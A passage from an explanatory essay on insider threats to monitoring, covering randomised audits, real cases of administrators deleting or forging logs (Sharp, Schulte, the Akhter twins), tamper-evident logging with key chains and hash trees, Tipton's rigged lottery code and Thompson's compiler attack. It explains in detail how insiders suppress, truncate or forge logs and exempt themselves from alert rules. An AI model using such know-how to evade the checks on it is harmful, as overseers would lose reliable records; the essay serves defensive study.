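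Delaying the choice of what to audit can eliminate the problem. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) describes hospitals, where staff need broad access to patients' records and some misuse it. Software flags suspicious access as it happens, and auditors examine a subset of these alerts at the end of each audit cycle. If the hospital waits until then to draw the subset, staff can't know which alerts will be examined when they open a record. This depends on the alerts surviving until the end of the cycle, and it doesn't work for ticket inspections, because inspectors have to check tickets during the journey.

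The harm from a partial leak also depends on how the organisation randomises its checks. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) compares schemes that protect each target equally often but differ in how well they work once an attacker learns whether one target is protected. For example, a company with four ledgers and enough auditors for two could toss a coin between auditing ledgers 1 and 2 and auditing ledgers 3 and 4, or it could pick any two at random. Either way, it audits each ledger half the time. But under the coin toss, an insider who sees auditors open ledger 1 knows that they won't audit ledgers 3 and 4. Under the random pick, each of the other three ledgers still has a one in three chance of an audit.

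### Knowing the live case

Knowledge of the draw is useful to an insider for a day, while knowledge of a live case is useful until the case closes. If he finds that he is a suspect, he can stop, run or prepare an explanation. Finding no case against him is also useful, and its value can be calculated much as it is for the tip-off.

Suppose an insider thinks there is a one in five chance that he is under investigation. If he is, the investigators will certainly catch his next theft, and if he isn't, nobody will. With a gain of g = 1 if he gets away with it and a loss of L = 9 if he is caught, stealing is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so he doesn't steal. Then he searches the case files, where he believes 80% of such cases appear, and finds no mention of himself. His estimate of the chance that he is under investigation falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 4.8%. Stealing is now worth about +0.52, so he steals,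 much as Hanssen went back to the Russians in 1999 after he found the FBI pursuing someone else.

If investigators keep such cases out of the files, as they finally did with Hanssen's, the chance is still one in five and the search has misled him.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long argued about what a defender may safely reveal. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out requirements for a military cipher. The second, as Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* translates it, is that the method "must not need to be kept secret" and should cause no problems if the enemy obtains it. Only the key, a small piece of information that users can change, has to stay secret. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* contrasts this with "security through obscurity" and counts it among the main design principles of modern ciphers.

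*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) argues that audits, like ciphers, should provide security even when everyone knows how they work. It models a hospital that audits its employees' access to health records, and assumes that employees know the audit strategy because they have watched it or because the hospital has published it.

This seems right for choosing what to audit. The rule corresponds to the method, and the draw, which the company makes afresh every day, corresponds to the key. The £50 rule fails the test because it involves no draw and so has no key.

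The principle fits less well with how auditors recognise misconduct, because a company can make a new draw every morning but can't replace everything its auditors know how to spot. The model so far has assumed what *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) calls "perfect capture", in which an inspector who meets a violator always catches him. If an audit reveals misconduct only with probability r, the condition becomes p × r ≥ g/(g + L). With the same payoffs as before and r = 0.6, the company must audit about 17% of days. If an insider learns what the auditors look for and disguises his thefts so that r drops to 0.2, the company must audit 50% of days. Once r is below 0.1, even daily audits won't deter him.

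An active investigation is even harder to protect. It has to stay secret, like a cryptographic key, but investigators can't replace it after a leak because the culprit is still the same person.

Kerckhoffs's principle is still a good standard for designing monitoring, and it doesn't require the organisation to publish its rules. The organisation should assume that the insider knows the rules, list what must still stay secret, and try to keep that list short. Monitoring has failed if it depends on insiders not knowing that nobody reads the logs.

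### Secrecy and openness

The argument for keeping monitoring secret is that people adapt to what they know about it. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) tested this in Chile, which bans the sale of Pacific hake every September while the fish reproduces. Officials visited street markets to penalise vendors who broke the ban. The researchers randomly varied how predictable and how frequent the visits were, and sent mystery shoppers to try to buy hake.

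Officials' visits to fish vendors on a predictable schedule were not effective at stopping illegal hake sales. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the routine sooner. They hid the hake, or kept it on ice and claimed that it had been caught in August, when it was still legal. Less frequent, unpredictable visits greatly reduced sales, even after allowing for the hidden fish. Fish vendors aren't insiders, but this evidence is unusually good because the researchers assigned the schedules at random and didn't rely on the officials' own records. The vendors had learned both when officials came and what they would accept as innocent. A random schedule makes the timing hard to predict, but vendors can still learn what officials will accept unless the checks themselves are partly secret or varied.

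Keeping the audit rule secret hides it from ordinary employees, but not from insiders with access to read it. An organisation that relies on employees overestimating the audit rate therefore fails to deter those insiders, who are the best placed to cheat, even if it deters everyone else.

Besides deterring misconduct, as already described, openness about monitoring is fairer to employees and allows outside review. Employees who know what the company checks can avoid innocent breaches and can object if the checks fall mostly on one group. If the audit rate is secret, only the people who run the monitoring know whether they are keeping to it.

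Ticket inspection shows that deterring offenders and catching them conflict less than they seem to. According to *Visible or Covert?* (2026), theory predicts that uniformed inspectors deter opportunists but let practised evaders spot and avoid them, while plainclothes inspectors catch more offenders and deter fewer. But a transport company can announce that its plainclothes inspectors check one passenger in twenty and still keep their identities secret. Seeing a uniformed inspector may still deter people more than reading that figure, so the company could reasonably use both kinds of inspector.

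An employer can similarly publish the audit rate, the penalties and the range of conduct it may check, while keeping secret which items are drawn for audit, the open cases and the finer signs its auditors look for. An outside reviewer can examine the confidential part and report whether the audits took place. This gives one more person read access, which seems a small drawback.

### Where the model breaks down

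The 10% threshold depends on payoffs that no employer really knows. If someone in debt values the theft at 5 instead of 1, his threshold is 5/14, or about 36%. Someone who expects to lose his job next month may have an L of only 1, which puts his threshold at 50%. A single published rate will therefore deter some employees and not others. In Blocki and colleagues' model, the records also differ in value to the employee, so the hospital has to consider those differences when it allocates its audits.

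Raising the penalty lowers the threshold, which falls to 1% when L = 99. But Blocki and colleagues count punishment as a harm to the employer too, because heavy fines can create a fearful workplace and reduce productivity. Harsh penalties also do more damage when auditors make mistakes. In Avenhaus's model, false alarms weaken deterrence by making honesty less attractive. Suppose auditors wrongly accuse one in three of the honest employees they audit, and a wrongly accused employee loses as much as a guilty one. The threshold then rises from 10% to about 14%.

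The model also assumes that the insider calculates whether stealing is worth the risk. Most people don't seem to need deterring. The chapter *Inspector Leadership* notes that in practice inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases. Avenhaus set moral motives aside in his analysis of Munich, where some passengers without a ticket had just left their monthly pass at home. For honest employees, the threshold overstates how much auditing the company needs. A published rate of 10% has little effect on someone who steals on impulse or is sure he will never be caught, so the company has to rely on catching him.

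## Altering the record: administrators and their own logs

Catching an insider after the fact depends on a record of what he did, and system administrators can usually change that record. Hanssen couldn't, so his searches were still in the FBI's log when someone finally looked. An administrator in his position might have searched for his own name and then deleted the log entry.

### Why the log is within an administrator's reach

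A log is usually an ordinary file or a database table. Software on the machine writes it, and the operating system controls who can change it by the same rules it applies to other files. Administrators have to repair damaged files, move data to new disks and install software, including the logging software, so they need accounts that those rules barely restrict. On a typical machine, this access also lets them change the log.

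Administrators need much of their power over logs for legitimate work. Log entries fill the disks of busy systems, so somebody has to decide how long to keep them and delete the older ones. Somebody also has to silence a faulty component that writes the same error a thousand times a second. Privacy rules may require a company to erase personal data from old logs. A company that banned everyone from altering or deleting its logs would probably have to make exceptions within a few months.

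An administrator can tamper with logging in several ways. *Suppression* stops the system from recording an act. *Deletion* removes recorded entries. *Truncation* cuts off the end of the log, so that the rest looks like a complete log that stops early. *Forgery* adds false entries or changes true ones.

Suppression prevents events from being recorded, while deletion and truncation remove records that already exist. Forgery misleads whoever later reviews the log, so that they see nothing wrong or blame somebody else. It is also the hardest to notice, because a well-forged log gives the reviewer no reason for suspicion, unlike an empty log on a busy server.

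### Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York company that makes wireless equipment. The Justice Department did not name the company in its announcements, but SecurityWeek identified it as Ubiquiti. Sharp had credentials for the company's accounts at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and GitHub, which stores source code. He was also the company's AWS administrator, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021).

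In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp downloaded gigabytes of his employer's confidential data. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), he altered the log retention policies, which set how long a system keeps its logs, to hide his activity, and falsified the names of session files to make it look as if his coworkers were responsible. Shortening a retention period causes the system itself to delete logs sooner, and the change can look like routine maintenance.

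The company then put Sharp on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021, while on that team, he posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded 50 bitcoin, worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a remaining weakness in the company's systems. When the company refused, he published some of the files. His place on the team presumably let him see at least part of what his colleagues had found, so he may have been able to read the investigation as well as alter the logs.

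Prosecutors' account of how Sharp was exposed comes from allegations in the 2021 announcement. He had hidden his internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), a service that relays a customer's traffic. During the download, his home internet connection failed temporarily, revealing his real address. The U.S. Department of Justice did not say whose log recorded it. Investigators also had records showing that he had bought the VPN service through PayPal in July 2020, and his access as an AWS administrator gave him no way to alter the record of that purchase. He told FBI agents that he hadn't used the VPN before the breach was discovered, and then that somebody else must have used his PayPal account.

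After the FBI searched his home in March 2021, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and falsely told journalists that an unknown hacker had the highest level of access to the company's AWS accounts. The company's shares fell by about 20%, a loss of more than $4 billion.

Prosecutors had charged him on four counts. In February 2023 he pleaded guilty to three: damaging a protected computer, wire fraud, and lying to the FBI. The plea did not cover the fourth, over the ransom threat. TechSpot reported that he asked for no prison time and called the affair an "unsanctioned security drill". The judge didn't accept this, and in May 2023 she sentenced him to six years and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution. His plea establishes his guilt on the three counts but doesn't confirm every detail in the charging announcement.

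### Joshua Schulte at the CIA

Joshua Schulte wrote software at the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which conducts cyber espionage against foreign governments and terrorist organisations. For a time he was also an administrator of a server that the center's developers used to build their tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (2024) describes what he did, based on court documents and trial evidence.

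In March 2016, the CIA moved Schulte to a different branch after disputes between him and another developer, and he lost his role in one of the development projects. The next month he used his administrator privileges to restore his own control of that project. When the CIA noticed, its managers warned him and ordered administrator privileges transferred from the developers to another division.

But Schulte had secretly opened an administrator session on one of the servers before he lost his privileges, and the session still worked afterwards. On 20 April, when the other developers had left the office, he used it to restore his privileges, break into the backups and copy the centre's entire archive of tools. He then reverted the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from home. WikiLeaks began publishing it in March 2017, nearly eleven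 months after the theft. Schulte repeatedly told the FBI that he wasn't responsible.

The announcement does not list the records that survived, but enough evidence remained for prosecutors to reconstruct the evening's events in order, including the deletion. A copy of a log in the backups would have offered little protection, because Schulte got into the backups too. Backups protect against an administrator only if he lacks the privileges to reach them and cannot grant himself those privileges.

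Sharp pleaded guilty, but Schulte went to trial three times. The first jury convicted him of contempt of court and false statements in March 2020. The second convicted him in July 2022 on eight counts of espionage and computer crime, two of them for sending harmful commands to a computer during the theft. The third convicted him in September 2023 over images of child sexual abuse. His 40-year sentence in 2024 covered all these convictions, so it is weak evidence of how courts punish tampering with logs.

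### Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter

The twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Sims identifies the contractor as Opexus in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

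A grand jury indicted the brothers that November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), which replaced the first set of charges, alleges that the company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m. and that he tried to connect five minutes later but couldn't. Muneeb still had access, according to the indictment, and at 4:56 he opened a government agency's database, blocked other users from changing it, and deleted it. By 5:52 he had allegedly deleted about 96 databases, many of which held freedom-of-information records or investigative files.

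At 4:59 Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the logs of the database servers, and at 5:44 he asked it about Windows logs. The indictment alleges that the brothers deleted event logs as well as databases. It also alleges that three days later a co-conspirator wiped both brothers' work laptops by reinstalling the operating systems.

The indictment does not give Muneeb's job title, but an account that can lock other users out of a database and delete it has an administrator's powers. His authority to use the account ended when the company fired him. Britain's National Protective Security Authority would still count him as an insider, because its definition includes people who once had authorised access.

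Prosecutors knew what Muneeb had typed into the AI tool and when. They also had a recording of a conversation between the brothers, who worked from the same home. At 5:14 Sohaib predicted that the authorities would raid the house, and Muneeb promised to clean up. Neowin's *Microsoft Teams becomes key witness in government database wipe crime*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, reports that the company's human resources department was recording the meeting at which it fired the twins. Its representative left within two minutes, but the brothers forgot to leave, and the recording continued.

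On 15 April 2026 Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sims reports that Muneeb has since written to the court from prison to try to withdraw the plea. Sohaib signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts on the same day as his brother, but changed his mind while the judge was questioning him. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) still allowed prosecutors to use the signed statement against him, without mentioning the plea.

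A jury convicted Sohaib on 7 May 2026 of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* gave his sentencing date as 9 September. The department's case page, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December without specifying which brother it is for.

The two convictions establish less about the logs than about the databases, because neither Muneeb's plea nor Sohaib's verdict, as the department describes them, includes a separate finding that anyone deleted event logs. The department's summary of the trial evidence says, however, that the brothers set out to destroy evidence. It also says they deleted the databases over "several hours", whereas the indictment alleges that Muneeb did so in under an hour.

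### The evidence they could not reach

Much of the known evidence against Sharp and the Akhters came from places where they had no power as administrators or didn't think to use it, such as a payment record and a recorded meeting. These cases are public because the tampering failed, so we can't conclude from them that tampering with logs doesn't work. If an administrator altered a log well enough, there would be no prosecution, and perhaps no suspicion that anything had happened, so we can't learn from court records how often that occurs.

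Luck played a large part in these cases. Sharp's internet connection happened to fail, and the twins happened to stay in the meeting. An organisation can rely less on such luck, chiefly by keeping a copy of the record where the administrator can't change it.

### Keeping the log out of reach

NIST's catalogue of protective measures covers this in control AU-9, "Protection of Audit Information". The basic control requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert somebody when it detects any of these. Optional enhancements add more specific measures.

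| Enhancement to AU-9 | What it makes harder | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Store the log on a physically separate system | Changing old entries from the machine where the act took place | Stopping new entries from leaving that machine |
| Write the log to write-once media | Changing an entry after the system has written it | Falsifying it beforehand, or destroying the disc |
| Let only a few privileged users manage the log | Tampering by all the other administrators | Tampering by those few |
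| Require two people to approve an action such as deletion | Tampering by one person acting alone | Tampering by two people who agree to it |
| Protect the log cryptographically | Changing entries without leaving a sign | Destroying the log openly |
| Store the log under a different operating system | Using one software flaw to break into both machines | Logging in to both with valid passwords |

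Storing a second copy of the logs under a different administrator would have helped most in these cases. If the company had sent its AWS logs to an account that Sharp could not manage, his change to the retention policy would not have affected the copy there. Logs have to be copied immediately, because a nightly copy would give someone with Muneeb Akhter's access most of a day to alter them first.

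Write-once media are a stricter form of the same idea. The hardware allows each part of the disc to be written only once, as with a recordable CD. NIST distinguishes this from a tape cartridge or USB drive with a write-protection switch, because anyone who can reach the switch can turn the protection off. Software can imitate write-once storage by refusing to delete anything before a fixed date, but its strength depends on whether an administrator can change the software or the date.

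Dual authorisation requires two people to approve a sensitive operation on the log. It is one form of separation of duties, the rule that nobody both performs a sensitive act and controls the check on it. NIST suggests rotating the task among different people to make collusion less likely. The risk would be higher with a pair such as two brothers who live together and work for the same contractor.

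Most organisations that follow NIST will not have all of these. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's companion volume of recommended starting controls for federal systems, adds the restriction to a few privileged users at the moderate level. At the high level it also adds separate storage and cryptographic protection. None of the baselines includes write-once media or dual authorisation, so an organisation uses them only if it decides that the risk justifies the trouble.

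### Locks and seals

Write-once media and separate storage make a log *tamper-resistant*, meaning that it is hard to alter. Cryptographic protection makes it *tamper-evident*, meaning that alterations are hard to hide. An administrator with full control of a machine can always wipe its disk. Cryptography can't prevent that, but it can stop him from passing off what remains as the original log.

That may be worth more than it seems, because a broken seal gives somebody a reason to look. In the invented chain of detection, where reviewers looked at only a tenth of the records, the chance of detection was about 5%. Suppose an administrator now destroys 80% of the relevant records, but the broken seal leads the company to review everything that is left. With the other figures unchanged, the chance becomes

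0.95 × 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.1026,

or about 10%. He has destroyed four-fifths of the evidence and doubled his chance of getting caught. The calculation is generous to the company, because the surviving fifth might be the least revealing part, and reviewers might recognise less of what they see. Without the seal, though, the same destruction would cut his risk to about 1%.

### Keys that the machine forgets

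A common way to seal a log entry is with a *message authentication code*, a short tag computed from the entry and a secret key. Anyone who has the key can use the tag to check whether the entry was altered, because producing a valid tag for an altered entry requires the key. But the machine needs the key to write its log, so an intruder who takes over the machine, or an administrator who already controls it, can find the key and make a valid tag for any entry.

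Bellare and Yee (1997), in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*, proposed that the machine should keep changing the key and destroy the old ones. Their design changed it after each period of time. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, changed it after every entry and also encrypted the entries, so that an intruder could not read the older part of the log. The authentication in the per-entry version works like this:

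1. Before logging starts, the machine and an outside verifier agree on a first key, K₁. The verifier stores a copy somewhere the machine's administrator can't reach.
2. When entry number i arrives, the machine computes its tag from the key Kᵢ, the number i and the text of the entry.
3. The machine computes the next key as Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ), where H is a *one-way function*. It is easy to compute forwards, but nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards.
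4. The machine erases Kᵢ.
5. To check the log later, the verifier starts from K₁, works out every key in turn, and compares every tag.

If an intruder seizes a machine just after it writes log entry 500, he finds only key K₅₀₁, because the machine has erased the first 500 keys. He can't work backwards from K₅₀₁ to any earlier key. If he changes entry 300, its tag will be wrong, and he can't make a correct one. If he removes entry 300 and renumbers the rest, the tags on entries 301 to 500 will all be wrong.

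From K₅₀₁ he can compute every later key, so he can invent harmless entries for 501 to 1,000 and give them valid tags. The verifier will find nothing wrong with any of the 1,000 entries. The scheme protects the first 500 but doesn't show when the takeover happened. The verifier has to learn that from other evidence, possibly from the last genuine entries.

The intruder can also cut off the end of the protected part. If entries 401 to 500 record how he got in, he can delete them and leave a log of 400 entries, all with valid tags. The verifier needs an outside count to catch this. If the machine regularly sends its current total to another office, and the last total it sent before the takeover was 480, a log that ends at 400 is incomplete. The intruder can still delete the last 20 entries, so the machine should report often.

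*A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2009) introduces a way to avoid most of this reporting. The machine combines all the tags so far into one and erases the separate tags. An intruder who cuts the log back to 400 entries would need the combined tag from entry 400, which the machine has destroyed.

This protection depends on the machine destroying its old keys, but backups can preserve them. If a backup of the whole machine from just after entry 400 still exists, it contains K₄₀₁, and anyone who obtains it can rewrite every entry from 401 onward. The risk is realistic, since Schulte broke into the backups and reverted a network to an earlier state. The logging key has to stay out of the backups, or inside a separate chip that won't release it.

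These schemes were mostly designed to deal with intruders, and administrators are a harder problem. An intruder might break in at entry 500, while an administrator may have had access since entry 1, or may have installed the logging program and kept a copy of K₁. Forward security still helps if an honest administrator later turns dishonest, because he cannot recover keys he never copied. It also helps if somebody else sets up the log. It gives no protection against an administrator who held the first key and planned the theft from the start.

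### Hash trees

Forward-secure logs also need a verifier who holds a secret, and a court or a customer might reasonably ask why they should trust the verifier. A *hash tree* lets anyone check a log without a secret.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. With SHA-256, a common standard, it is always 32 bytes long, and nobody knows how to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. For a log of eight entries, the logging program hashes each entry, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes. It repeats this to get two, then a single hash at the top, called the *root*. Changing any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

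To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the program needs to supply only three hashes: those of entry 4, the pair 1 and 2, and the group 5 to 8. The checker hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get the hash of the pair 3 and 4. Combining that with the hash of the pair 1 and 2 gives the hash of the group 1 to 4, and combining that with the hash of the group 5 to 8 gives the root. If this root matches one the checker already trusts, entry 3 was in the log when the program computed the trusted root.

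Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Sending the checker a separate hash of every entry would take about 34 million bytes.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, adapted the hash tree to a log that keeps growing. Their version can also prove that today's log is yesterday's with new entries added only at the end. They tested a prototype on 80 million real log events. A proof that a given event was in the log took about 3 kilobytes, compared with as much as 800 megabytes for an older method that linked the entries in a single chain.

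The web now uses hash trees on a large scale to expose tampering with logs. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has vouched for it. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs of certificates, built as hash trees, which website owners can search for certificates they never requested. A log's operator signs the root of its tree at intervals, and outsiders can demand proof that each new tree extends the last.

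### Who holds the root

A hash tree alone does not stop the administrator of the machine that stores it from altering the log. He can change entry 3, recompute the three hashes above it, and produce a new tree as consistent as the old one. With a million entries, he would have to recompute about twenty hashes, which takes a computer a tiny fraction of a second. Nothing in the new tree would show that the old one had existed.

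Someone outside the organisation therefore has to hold the old root. It is only 32 bytes, so the organisation can send it to its auditors or a rival company, or print it in a newspaper. To change the old log undetected, the administrator would then have to find a different log with the same root, which nobody knows how to do. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, and the root reveals nothing useful about its contents, so this is one of the few checks on an administrator that an organisation can entrust to a stranger with little risk.

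The root protects the log only once it has been sent outside the organisation. If the machine sends a root every hour and records 1,000 entries an hour, an administrator can still rewrite up to 1,000 entries before the next root goes out. He might also send one root to the auditors and a different one to the customers, and keep a separate log to match each. Both groups would then receive valid proofs about different histories, and they would find out only by comparing their roots. "Certificate Transparency" describes this danger, which is the main reason to give the root to several outsiders who talk to one another.

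Sealing a log also takes processing time, and a logger that falls behind on a busy machine may drop records. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a system designed to reduce this overhead for records made by the Linux kernel. In tests, Nitro performed 2 to 10 times better than earlier tamper-evident loggers on realistic workloads and 10 to 25 times better under heavy load, with almost no lost records. These figures compare Nitro with other secure loggers, not with unprotected logging, so some overhead remains. Still, slow performance is becoming a weaker reason to leave logs unsealed.

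### True seals on false entries

Sealing a log preserves every entry in it, including false ones. Sharp made his sessions look like his colleagues' work. If he had done so before the system sealed the entries, a hash tree would have preserved the false names and shown that nobody had altered them since. Passwords cause a similar problem. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, on 1 February 2025 Sohaib Akhter looked up the password of a person who had complained to a federal agency and gave it to his brother. Someone then used it to log in to that person's email account. Even a perfect log of the account would have recorded a login with the correct password.

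These methods also do little against suppression. If an administrator turns logging off before he acts, there is no entry to seal. Numbered entries and regular reports to an outside office can show that the log recorded nothing for an hour, but not what happened in that hour. The best defence is probably to record the same act in several places under different administrators, so that he would have to turn off every log at once.

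Somebody also has to read the log. The FBI's log of Hanssen's searches survived intact for years, but nobody reviewed it, so sealing it against tampering would have made no difference.

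## Building or running the monitoring

An insider who writes the alert rules or reads the alerts can avoid detection without altering the log. Suppose a company's software raises an alert whenever an employee copies more than 500 files in a day, and the engineer who wrote the rule exempted his own account. The log still records every file he copies, and a hash tree would confirm that nobody has changed an entry. The list of alerts is accurate too, because his copying never triggered one.

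Being able to build the monitoring is different in kind from being able to alter its records. If an administrator deletes an entry, a copy of the original kept elsewhere can expose the change. But an account that the monitoring was built to exempt never triggers an alarm, so there is no original to copy. An auditor would have to notice that alarms were missing even though the record contained everything its rules required.

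Testing the whole system may not help much to catch an insider who has exempted his own account from the monitoring. If a company with 1,000 employees plants fake thefts in 20 accounts chosen at random, it has a 2% chance of including his. Even then, if the monitoring catches only 5% of thefts in the other accounts, a miss in his would not stand out.

Someone who runs the monitoring can get the same result by reviewing an alarm and judging that it was nothing.

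### Eddie Tipton's random numbers

Eddie Tipton worked from 2003 to 2015 for the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa body that runs games for its member lotteries and supplies the computers that draw the numbers. He wrote software for those computers and, according to Courthouse News' report on the Iowa Court of Appeals' decision in his case, helped draft their security policies. CBS News' *Mastermind Of Lottery Fraud Admits He Rigged Jackpots* says he was information security director only in his last two years there, so he rigged his first draw well before then.

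A number generator isn't itself monitoring, but nobody can tell from a set of winning numbers whether the draw was fair, since every set of six is equally likely. So the lotteries had to rely on outsiders to certify Tipton's code and on security rules he had helped to write.

Normally the computer took a reading from a Geiger counter, which measures radiation, and fed it into a formula that produced the winning numbers. Tipton's code bypassed the reading after 8 p.m. on the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, if that day was a Wednesday or Saturday. The formula then started from values that Tipton could work out in advance, such as the name of the machine and the range of numbers in the game. Wisconsin's Megabucks game, in which players pick 6 numbers out of 49, has about 14 million possible results. His code cut these to a few hundred, according to Reader's Digest's *This Man Rigged the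 Lottery Five Times Before He Got Caught*.

The night before a Colorado draw in November 2005, he ran the program over and over on a test computer and wrote the possible results on a legal pad. He gave the pad to his brother Tommy and told him to play every result on it. In December 2007 his friend Robert Rhodes won a Wisconsin jackpot the same way, and the state paid out $783,257.72 after tax.

### Why certification missed it

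Outsiders did check the software. *Criminal Complaint* (2016), by Freymiller, an agent of Wisconsin's justice department, sets out the state's case against Tipton and draws on an analysis by the consultant Herb Delahanty. Delahanty knew that the association would have sent its code for external verification before a lottery used it. He compared the file on Wisconsin's machines with the one the association had submitted and found that they differed. The certifiers may therefore have properly checked a file that the machines weren't running.

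Rhodes told investigators how Tipton claimed to have done this. By his account, Tipton compiled the code in front of a video camera, while an external auditor watched online, and still managed to put in his own version with the same size and *checksum*. A checksum is a short number computed from a file so that people can spot changes. Simple checksums are easy to match on purpose, unlike the SHA-256 hashes used to seal logs. Rhodes said Tipton also told him that the altered code would spread whenever somebody copied the software onto another machine. This account is secondhand, and Rhodes was negotiating with prosecutors at the time. Tipton had other opportunities, because he serviced the machines, sometimes remotely, and helped update Wisconsin's software in late 2007, shortly before Rhodes won.

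Trying out the machines would probably not have exposed the code either. Each of the three dates falls on a Wednesday or Saturday in about two years out of seven, and the code then worked for the last four hours of the day. That makes

3 × 2/7 × 4 ≈ 3.4 hours a year.

Someone who tested a machine at a random moment had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of picking one of those hours. Even then, a single draw would have looked random. The tester would have had to run many draws and notice that the same results kept coming up.

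Yet anyone who examined the right file could have found the code fairly easily. Reader's Digest reports that it hadn't been hidden. A byte-by-byte comparison of the installed file with the certified one would have revealed the substitution regardless of the checksum result. Delahanty reported the result of such a comparison in January 2016, more than eight years after the Wisconsin win.

### How Tipton was caught

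In December 2010, Tipton bought a ticket himself at a shop in Des Moines, and it won $16.5 million in the Hot Lotto game. Association employees were not allowed to play, so he needed someone else to claim the money. A Canadian lawyer tried first, and then a trust acting for a company in Belize. Iowa requires winners to give their names, and the lottery refused to pay.

Investigators had a recording of the purchase but did not know who the buyer was. In October 2014 they released it publicly, and several people who had worked with Tipton recognised his voice. One of them worked for the Maine Lottery, where, according to Reader's Digest, Tipton had carried out a security audit. An investigator told A&E that the tipsters said where Tipton worked, but that at first nobody specifically mentioned he had written the program that picked the numbers.

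At Tipton's trial in 2015, prosecutors had no rigged code to show the jury, because the Iowa computers had been wiped. They argued that he had used a visit to the draw room on 20 November 2010 to insert a program that later deleted itself. The room's cameras had recorded only about one second per minute of the visit. Houston Press reports that the association had bought the cameras from a company owned by a colleague's brother, and that the colleague kept the recordings in his basement. Another employee testified that the cameras had been faulty since they were installed. Tipton's lawyer argued that the prosecutor was treating the absence of evidence as proof.

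The jury convicted Tipton anyway, but the objection had some force until investigators examined Wisconsin's old machines, which the lottery there had kept in locked storage since 2013. Delahanty recreated the conditions of four draws between 2007 and 2010 and got exactly the winning numbers. One of the four took place on 29 December 2010, the same day as the Hot Lotto draw. The same code could therefore explain the Iowa win, and Tipton may have only adjusted the clocks in the draw room that November, which was the official reason for his visit.

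In July 2016 the Court of Appeals upheld the conviction for tampering and reversed the one for trying to redeem the ticket. The Iowa Supreme Court threw out the tampering charge in June 2017 because the state had brought it after the three-year time limit. Prosecutors can get an extra year in fraud cases, but according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *State v. Tipton* (2017), the state hadn't shown that it investigated with due diligence. Midpage (2017) reports that the court sent the redeeming charge back for a new trial. *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement* (Laird, 2017) describes how the court criticised the state for spending more than three years on leads it could have followed sooner.

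Six days after the ruling, Tipton pleaded guilty to ongoing criminal conduct. He told the judge he had written code that let him "technically predict winning numbers" and had passed the numbers to others. He received a sentence of up to 25 years. His plea and the Wisconsin machines are much better evidence of the rigging than the overturned verdict.

### Thompson's argument about compilers

Wisconsin could have avoided the switched file by getting the source code, having experts read every line, and turning it into a working program itself. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, argued in his Turing Award lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that even this isn't enough.

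People write programs as *source code*, which other programmers can read. A *compiler* translates the source into the machine code that a computer runs. An inspector who reads the source therefore learns what the program will do only if the compiler translates it faithfully.

Thompson imagined a compiler that inserts a secret password when it compiles the program that checks users' passwords at login. The login program's source code is unchanged, so reading it would not reveal the password. An inspector might still find the trick in the compiler's source code.

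But a compiler is also a program, and programmers often use the existing version to compile the next one. Thompson therefore added a rule that makes the compiler recognise its own source and put both tricks into the new version. Once a compromised compiler is in use, its builder can delete the tricks from the source. Every later version will still inherit them, and an inspector can read all the source of both programs without finding anything wrong.

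Reading a program's source code can't show that the program is safe if the compiler is compromised. This doesn't mean that any given compiler is compromised, and inspection is still useful because plenty of malicious code is visible in the source. Thompson's trick is also somewhat fragile, because the compiler has to keep recognising itself as programmers rewrite it, and a large enough change might break the recognition.

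Inspectors could read the machine code instead, but it is far longer and much harder to follow. They would also need programs to display it, and whoever built those could have tampered with them too. Thompson pointed out that the same trick could be hidden lower down, in the software that loads programs or in the hardware, where it would be even harder to find.

### Wheeler's second compiler

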